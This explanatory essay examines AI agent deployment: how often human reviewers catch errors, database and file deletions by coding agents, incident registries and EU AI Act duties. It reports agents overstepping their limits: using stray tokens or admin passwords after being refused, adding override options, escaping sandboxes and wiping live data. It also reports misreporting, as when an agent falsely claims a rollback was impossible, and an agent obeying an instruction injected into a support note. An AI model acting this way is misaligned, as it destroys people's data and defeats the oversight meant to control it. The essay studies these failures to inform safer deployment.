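A deployer can narrow what a system does without choosing a less capable model. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 patient messages a day and wants software to send each one to the right member of staff. A general model misdirects 2% of them and a specialised model 3%, so the general model makes ten fewer mistakes a day. But if the clinic also lets the general model write prescriptions, and it issues a dangerous one for every 10,000 messages, it puts a patient at risk every ten days. The clinic can avoid that risk and keep the better accuracy by allowing the general model only to choose from a list of staff.

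The clinic has then given up generality in how it uses the model, though the model itself is still general. It still has to test the model on its own messages, because a high score on medical questions doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise which message is urgent. Each further job needs its own test, so a clinic that wants the model to do 50 jobs may find it cheaper to have staff check its work.

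## Do human supervisors catch the errors?

Checking the model's work helps the clinic only if its staff notice the mistakes. The online shop's reviewer was assumed to catch 70% of the refund agent's errors. In experiments, reviewers have caught anything from a seventh of the errors to most of them, and we have good reason to expect that share to fall as agents improve.

### What a reviewer needs

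To catch an agent's errors, a reviewer needs enough time to look at each action, some information that doesn't come from the agent, enough knowledge of the work to recognise a bad result, and the freedom to reject it. Errors also have to turn up often enough that the reviewer keeps looking for them.

Human supervision gets weaker as the agent gets better. A better agent works faster, so the reviewer has less time for each action. It also takes on harder tasks, which are more difficult to check. People defer to an algorithm more as checking gets harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Reviewers who no longer do the work themselves get out of practice. Refusing an action also becomes awkward, because a reviewer who objects to a very accurate agent will often be wrong, and a manager sees the delay but not the accident that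 a refusal prevented.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this problem the "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents and argues that developers leave oversight to users without giving them the means to carry it out.

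Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, all of which a person reviews. The agent improves over time, but the reviewer becomes less attentive.

| Agent's error rate | Reviewer's catch rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Reviews per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| 2% | 40% | 80 | 120 | 125 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 10 | 40 | 1,000 |

The final agent makes a tenth as many errors as the first, but uncaught errors fall only from 1.0% to 0.4% of actions. They rise in the middle row because the reviewer relaxed faster than the agent improved. At the shop's two minutes per review and $30 an hour, the cost of catching one error also rises, from $25 to $1,000. These catch rates are invented, so the question is how well real reviewers do.

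### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should have caught an error in it. Researchers usually measure it by mixing wrong advice in with correct advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's ordinary recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

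The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it was right about 62% of the time on the three with flawed advice. The training clearly did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

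*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

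Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong on 30% of mammograms. A trial with a more accurate system found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment in only 12. They may not have caught all of the other 108 errors, since some pathologists may have reached a wrong diagnosis on their own.

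In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. They replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and used the AI's answer to correct their own in 29. Time pressure didn't make them switch to wrong answers more often, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

Doctors may also rely on AI less in ordinary practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who hadn't. The two sets of notes were barely distinguishable, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot. However, copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed.

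### Whether people and AI do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, still the usual baseline, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises it, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall looks bigger than in 2024, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.52, so it may not have grown. The estimate is also based on only 171 results, because most studies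 didn't test the AI alone.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out an exception in the 2024 analysis. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination usually outperformed either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. A human reviewer is therefore most useful while the agent is the weaker of the two, which fits the earlier example of the official who added more errors than he removed. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a consistent result from a 2026 medical trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

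In most of these experiments, a person received advice and then made the decision, rather than approving an agent's actions. Human supervision of the new analysis was also limited. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues personally checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI model did the larger audit.

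### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents provide more direct evidence because many of them ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. Many of those rejections probably reflect users' preferences rather than any danger in the plan, but they suggest that people engage when they have something worth judging.

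Users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's research into agent autonomy. Notes on that research at jc-aiwiki put the share above 40% among users with 750 or more sessions. The notes also show that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Some of them have probably switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

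Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

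Anthropic published these results while promoting its automated check. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a deleted database would have done them no harm, and programmers may be more careful with their own code. But the testers had as little to lose at the start of a session as at the end, so indifference alone doesn't explain the decline. If the refund shop's reviewer caught 13.6% of errors instead of 70%, the shop would lose $8,640 a month instead of $3,000.

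People without a software background did better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 of them to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, though they spent only about eight seconds on each request.

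Some of the actions participants let through were hardly errors, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 allowed. More worryingly, 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which probably kept people more alert than they would be with one dangerous command among dozens.

Approval has also failed in real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, it might show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script would do to the user's files.

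### Reviewing finished code

Code review has a better record. Before a change is merged into a shared project, another programmer usually reads it and decides whether to accept it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merged changes written by agents led to bugs slightly less often than those written by people, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four development stages it compared. This doesn't prove that reviewers caught the agents' mistakes, since agents may have received easier tasks, but it gives no sign that reviewers were approving bad code.

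Reviewers also seem to examine AI-written code more closely. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), they exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code. But the attention varies a lot by product. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, of the five agents it studied, Copilot's changes received the most human reviews, 3.6 on average. Claude Code's changes waited longest for a first review, a median of 12.6 hours.

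Unlike a person clicking through permission requests, a code reviewer can spend an hour on a change and run the tests themselves, and other programmers expect them to send bad work back. Reviewers may lose these advantages at companies where each engineer is now responsible for dozens of times as much code as in 2024.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who stops practising may lose the ability to find errors. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed there without AI, some before its introduction and some after. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 procedures.

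The doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

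| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI, and afterwards neither group differed significantly from where it started. The Norwegian researchers planned the comparison in advance and followed the same doctors throughout, which makes their result somewhat more convincing, but with only 13 doctors they could have missed a small loss of skill. The risk of skill loss is plausible but not established. It could be more serious for people who supervise agents, because these doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, while someone who only approves an agent's work may stop doing that work altogether.

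### Lawyers who sign for invented cases

Courts keep finding citations to nonexistent cases in filings that lawyers have signed, even though those lawyers have nearly everything a reviewer needs. They know the law, can look up a citation in minutes, can refuse to sign, and risk a fine if they are careless.

The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The database had 129 cases in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and Charlotin had counted 1,352 by April 2026. On 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill.

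These figures include people who represent themselves, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing. The total would also have risen with the use of AI even if lawyers had checked as carefully as ever. Still, some failures are hard to excuse. In August 2026 a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

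A recent Delaware case is a clearer example of a signature that made a lawyer responsible for a document without ensuring that they had checked it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local lawyer received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

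Lawyers can't avoid hallucinations by buying specialised software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools. It also mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, a duty lawyers largely had already. Software that looked up every citation before a court accepted the filing would probably catch more invented citations, because whether a case exists is one of the few legal questions a computer can settle.

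### Ways to make review work

The simplest remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms that let people review a plan before the agent starts, or that flag irreversible actions. In Yan's experiment, one group saw only the ten actions a model had selected for review. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% in the group that saw all 18, so the selection saved effort but did not make people more vigilant. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask first, and they usually approved its requests.

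How well selective review works also depends on how accurately actions are selected for it. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with its testers having caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, because reading a few important changes closely is a very different job from answering hundreds of requests.

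An agent could instead ask for help when it is unsure. The Singapore report cites Anthropic's finding that agents check in more often as tasks become more complex. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask. In the Princeton reliability tests, some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors at telling their successes from their failures on general office-style tasks.

Explanations do not reliably help supervisors catch an AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more in studies where its advice came with explanations. But in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* cites, biased advice made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove that harm. Explanations may make people more willing to accept advice, whether it is good or bad, which would account for both findings.

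A second reviewer helps more, but not with every kind of error. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. They estimated its performance by recombining more than 41,000 past human decisions on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

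The method did better on average because the AI was right 77% of the time, and people who received its advice ignored too much of it. But it was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the person and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the advice directly rejected it 80% of the time. If a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal, a company would do better to require everyone's agreement before the agent acts.

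The second reviewer can also be an AI. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging a change. It would be a poor replacement for human reviewers, since it missed a fifth of what they had found. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered only after merging. That figure is more useful to a company that already has human reviewers, because those bugs had got past the project's own checks.

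A company can also plant errors in the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, and block them before they take effect. If an agent makes 50 errors in 10,000 actions, planting 150 more raises the error rate from one in 200 to about one in 50. This might keep reviewers alert, though the evidence is indirect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or reviewers would learn to spot only the fakes.

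Planting errors can measure reviewers' attention even if it doesn't improve it. A reviewer who catches 30 of the 150 planted errors has a true catch rate of roughly 14% to 27%. The same test would help show whether a high agreement rate, such as the 91% in Utah's prescription pilot, comes from good recommendations or inattentive reviewers.

### When supervision mainly assigns blame

Supervision reduces risk when the supervisor has a manageable number of consequential decisions to make and can check them against something other than the agent's own account. Programmers who test a proposed change are often in that position, as are pathologists who examine the slide themselves. When someone has already answered 50 permission requests and can't tell what the next command will do, their approval mostly determines who gets blamed if something goes wrong.

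Blaming the reviewer has some value, because the prospect of a fine gives lawyers a reason to check, and an injured customer needs someone to hold responsible. But blame is a poor substitute for catching the error, and it is unfair to a reviewer who never had a realistic chance of catching it. A company that hasn't measured what share of errors its reviewers catch should calculate its expected losses as if nobody were checking, and deploy the agent only if it could accept those losses.

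## Do low-stakes deployments stay low-stakes?

A company that can't rely on its reviewers can still let an agent work alone on jobs where mistakes do little harm. This assumes that the company can tell in advance which jobs those are. In several accidents in 2025 and 2026, an agent given a small job, such as rebuilding a test environment, deleted live data.

The best-known early case is the Replit deletion of July 2025. The founder of SaaStr was building an application with Replit's agent and had declared a freeze on changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway and told him a rollback was impossible. But the platform's rollback restored the data, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026).

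### Small jobs, large losses

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent hit a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The company's founder, Jer Crane, recounts the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

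Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The volume held the live database. Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation, along with the backups stored on it. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

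Crane wrote this account before the data came back. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that PocketOS recovered it two days later because Railway had its own backups. Railway has confirmed the main facts, so the case doesn't rest on the owner's word alone. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, while programs using the interface had no such delay. Railway has since added the delay for programs too.

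The only source for the July case is a developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) summarises in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. Claude Opus 5 had direct access to the site's live database, with permission to run commands and fix structural problems.

The agent ran a command that compares versions of that structure. The command needs a scratch database, which the software empties first, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. The software wiped all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from out-of-date files, so two tables disappeared. Nothing stopped the agent because its login allowed the change and nobody had to approve it. The developer could restore much of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild part of the site.

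In September, another developer tried to keep the stakes low. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that he asked Claude Code to copy the files of a program for analysing stock options, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. The agent completed ten repair jobs without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 folders that were links to the live files. While deleting the old copy, the agent followed the links and deleted the live files they led to.

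The agent deleted about 55,550 files, 48,218 of them live. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that this took 103 seconds, more than 500 files a second, so nobody could have stepped in. The agent also destroyed the contents of the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer restore the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable and notes that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. This story, too, rests on the owner's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

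The October case was probably not an AI accident. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and the agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series weeks before its premiere. Landymore (2026) repeated the story in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, along with a broadcaster's comment that the main problem was a backup that didn't work. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that an investigation by the broadcaster, TV4, had found human error and no AI involvement. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to re-edit the whole series and the launch moved to 2027.

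### The agent's reach

In the three cases that did involve agents, the jobs were to finish a routine task in a test environment, rework some web pages and rebuild a test copy. Each owner could reasonably have called the job low-stakes. The losses were large because the agents could reach live data through a stray token, a database login or a set of links. A deployer should judge the stakes by the worst thing an agent can do with everything it can reach, including access nobody meant to give it.

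Experience is a poor guide to that worst case. As with the refund shop, most of the expected loss can come from a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Suppose an agent does 200 small jobs a month, and one job in 20,000 destroys a live database. The owner has an 89% chance of getting through the first year without a disaster, and would then probably call the work low-stakes. The developer in the September case had even less experience to go on, having seen only ten jobs go well.

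Even people whose job is to contain AI systems misjudge what those systems can reach. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several tests from last summer in which models got out of environments meant to isolate them. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and one of these went unnoticed for months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 looked up answers instead of solving the problem, using an internet connection its testers had not intended to provide. Accidental openings, such as configuration errors, caused several of the cases. These tests involved difficult security tasks, so they show that isolation can fail, but not how often it would fail for an agent doing office work.

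Kaya and colleagues gave agents tasks in simulated company databases and left an administrator's password in one of the tables to see whether they would use it. The agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials (0.6%), mostly after the database had refused something they tried, but in most trials they never saw the password. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. The researchers tested only small open models that run on a laptop, and larger commercial ones may behave differently. However, PocketOS's agent ran on a leading commercial model and did much the same thing.

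Safeguards that work on people can also fail with agents. Prisma, which makes database software, points out that when a warning blocks an automated command, the error message often includes the option that overrides it. An agent trying to complete the command may add that option. Prisma cites a case where a request to add one field to a database ended with 87 deleted tables, because a settings file pointed to the live system.

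### Would better permissions have prevented this?

Many engineers would answer that these are ordinary access-control failures, and that a person or a simple script with the same permissions could have done the same damage. Amazon gave this answer after a December 2025 outage in its cloud business. The Financial Times had reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, chose to delete and re-create an environment. A spokesperson said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Gizmodo replied that an agent had made this mistake, even if a person could have made it too.

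An earlier deletion is good evidence for Amazon's side of the argument. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume through the same interface and lost a live database. The customer's post on Railway's help forum, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), describes this as a personal mistake and doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If Railway had added the 48-hour delay that week, PocketOS could have undone its agent's mistake.

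Narrower permissions would probably have prevented most of the losses.

| Case | Would narrower permissions have prevented the loss? | What else would have limited it? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes, if the token could only change domains | A delay before deletion, or backups stored elsewhere |
| Website database, July | Yes, if the agent could change only a test database | Approval for structural changes |
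| 48,000 files, September | Yes, if the agent could read the live files but not delete them | A copy of the repository on another machine |
| Swedish television series | Unclear, since TV4 blames a person | A working backup |

The September case is the clearest. The agent needed to read the live files to copy them, but never needed to delete them. Read-only access would have protected them even if nobody had known about the 614 links.

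The PocketOS case is less simple. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered narrower tokens, though it didn't make the choice obvious. But the ones he describes are mostly limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, not to a kind of action. A token for managing the live site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the live site's data. With the tokens on offer, Crane could have limited the damage but may not have been able to rule it out.

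Kaya and colleagues' experiments show more generally what permissions can and can't do. In one part of the study, they scripted 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or running a test cleanup on live data, and ran them on four common databases. They then compared full access with "least privilege", where a login gets only the rights it needs for its ordinary work.

Least privilege blocked every attempt to delete a table, change a table's structure or wipe everything. But it stopped only a quarter of the mass row deletions and none of the mass row changes, because an application needs to delete and change rows. It also did nothing when a cleanup meant for test data ran on live data, or when the script used an administrator's password.

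Backups did better. Without them, 68 of 80 mistakes permanently destroyed protected data, but none did with the minimum backup each database's maker recommends. This result is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers made the backup just before the mistakes. A real company would usually also have to recover orders placed since its last backup.

Tests with live agents gave similar results. On the PostgreSQL database, agents permanently destroyed original records in 21 of 432 trials with full access and in 21 of 432 with least privilege. In 11 of the full-access cases, the agent had followed an instruction planted in a customer support note. When the database blocked an agent from emptying or deleting a table to free up space, the agent sometimes deleted rows instead. On Valkey, restricted access cut such losses from 48 trials to none, because nearly all of them came from wipe commands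 that the restrictions blocked.

In more than half of the full-access trials with permanent losses, the agents destroyed only a backup copy stored next to the original data. Usually they had been told to remove everything not on a list, and the backup wasn't on it. In 61 trials, the task was just to free up disk space. A company might not notice such a loss until it needed the backup, so a cleanup that looks harmless can make a later mistake much harder to recover from.

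A deletion at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, shows why backups need to be out of the agent's reach. In February 2026, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to move a different, much smaller website to Amazon's cloud, as he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. A small set-up mistake on a new laptop left the software unable to identify which systems were real, according to Fortune. The agent ran a command that deleted the course platform's database and its automatic snapshots. Grigorev got the data back a day later only because Amazon's support staff had a snapshot that the agent couldn't delete. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he takes responsibility and argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

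The access-control reply is therefore largely right about these cases, but access controls don't make agents as safe as other software. An ordinary script does what its author wrote, whereas PocketOS's agent chose to delete a volume, looked for a token and used it for something the token's owner never intended. Permissions that were loose but harmless for years can become dangerous once an agent tries everything it has access to. The reply is also compatible with Narayanan's claim, because a company that removes an agent's access to live data has given up high stakes. Amazon gave up some autonomy too, since it now requires peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

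### When users raise the stakes

Users can raise the stakes of a deployment even if the company has removed every credential from the system. Someone may use a general chatbot to plan a birthday party one day and ask it about mixing medicines the next. The chatbot's abilities haven't changed, but a wrong answer can now kill someone. Permission settings can't prevent this, because the user is the one who acts on the answer.

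Having users review a chatbot's answers before acting on them is a weak safeguard for health questions. People who ask about their symptoms usually lack the knowledge to spot a bad answer, and someone in a mental health crisis may be in no state to question one.

Florida sued OpenAI over harms of this kind in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that it wants to work with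 the states on industry-wide policies.

The states still have to prove these allegations. Even if ChatGPT gave harmful answers, a court would have to decide whether they caused the harm, which is difficult when a person was already ill or in distress. OpenAI's reply is also incomplete, because protections for children may address part of the complaint but do little for an adult who follows dangerous medical advice.

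Rare uses add up in a popular product. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 involves a crisis. That makes 10,000 crises a day, and if the chatbot handles 99% of them well, it still handles 100 badly. The product is therefore not low-stakes, even though most of its conversations are trivial.

A chatbot company could make its chatbot less general by having it refuse medical questions, or less autonomous by having it pass people in crisis to trained staff. Both options depend on recognising the dangerous conversations, and both have drawbacks. Refusals would deny good advice to people who have no doctor to ask, a concern that also influenced Utah's decisions about prescription renewals. The company can reasonably accept some risk for that benefit, but it should then test the chatbot as a system that gives medical advice.

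### Incident counts and the missing total

Nobody knows how often agents cause such accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the most careful attempt to collect them, contains 487 records of events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. Most are attacks or demonstrations of security flaws. In 92 records, a system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. In another 36, a person acted on an AI system's output, such as medical advice, and 31 of these involved real harm.

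A second study, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), searched two public databases of AI incidents and found 695 involving agents. The two totals differ partly because Kumar and colleagues include weaknesses that researchers demonstrated before anyone was hurt, while the second study looked for failures in the interaction between agents and people.

Neither total comes with a count of uneventful runs, so neither gives a failure rate, a problem Pan and colleagues complained about in AI failure reports generally. Eighty-seven harmful failures would be a rate of nearly 1% if agents had done 10,000 jobs, but less than one in a million if they had done 100 million. The true number of failures is also unknown, since a company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone.

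The missing total can make the data seriously misleading. Among the registry's records of generative AI systems that took actions, real harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems and 8% of those in which a person had to approve actions. This gap is weak evidence for human approval, because almost all the records with approval came from researchers reporting weaknesses, which rarely hurt anyone, whereas many of the records on autonomous systems came from accidents and attacks. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry for how each event came to light, the figures were 45% and 41%. Even these figures don't measure the effect of approval, because only three of the full registry's approval records came from real accidents or attacks.

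The registry also rarely shows whether a safeguard worked, because its sources don't give this information for 390 of the 487 records. The sources also contain too little on whether the damage was reversible or how much money it cost. A deployer would most want these facts when deciding whether a job is low-stakes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge these gaps, and that their employer sells security products for agents.

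Public reports can also be wrong. The registry's curators require a source and a quotation for every record, but they point out that these prove only that someone made the claim. A researcher who relied on the first headlines from Sweden would have recorded an AI accident that apparently never happened.

AI companies could supply much of the missing total, since many agents send each step of their work to a model on a company's servers. The companies would need to group the runs by what the agent could access, because a million uneventful runs in sealed test environments would be little evidence that an agent is safe on a laptop that holds the password to a live database.

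## Which property laws and proposals regulate

Companies usually decide which jobs are safe for an agent, and they sometimes get it wrong. Lawmakers can overrule them, but first have to choose whether a legal duty depends on what a system is used for, how many things it can do, or how far it acts without a person. Each of these criteria misses cases that another would catch.

Suppose a software company sells a general agent for office work, such as answering email and keeping records. A clinic connects the agent to its prescribing system so it can renew patients' prescriptions. The vendor has not changed the product and the model is no more capable than before, but the agent's mistakes can now put patients in hospital.

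### Rules triggered by stakes

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly regulates AI systems by their use. It treats a system as high-risk if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, which include employment, education and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must assess, or a safety component of such a product.

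The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must manage its risks, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch, and in experiments, training did not stop physicians from following wrong advice.

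These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed areas and August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that compliance was harder than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

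A general agent has no single use, so its classification depends heavily on how its provider describes it. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. The provider of a general agent would therefore have to restrict its product clearly or accept the high-risk duties, which comes close to regulating generality.

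Giving up autonomy brings no similar relief. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. A clinic's system would be in the same category whether or not a doctor approves every renewal. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, says regulators would assess connected agents as a whole, so dividing the work among several agents wouldn't help either.

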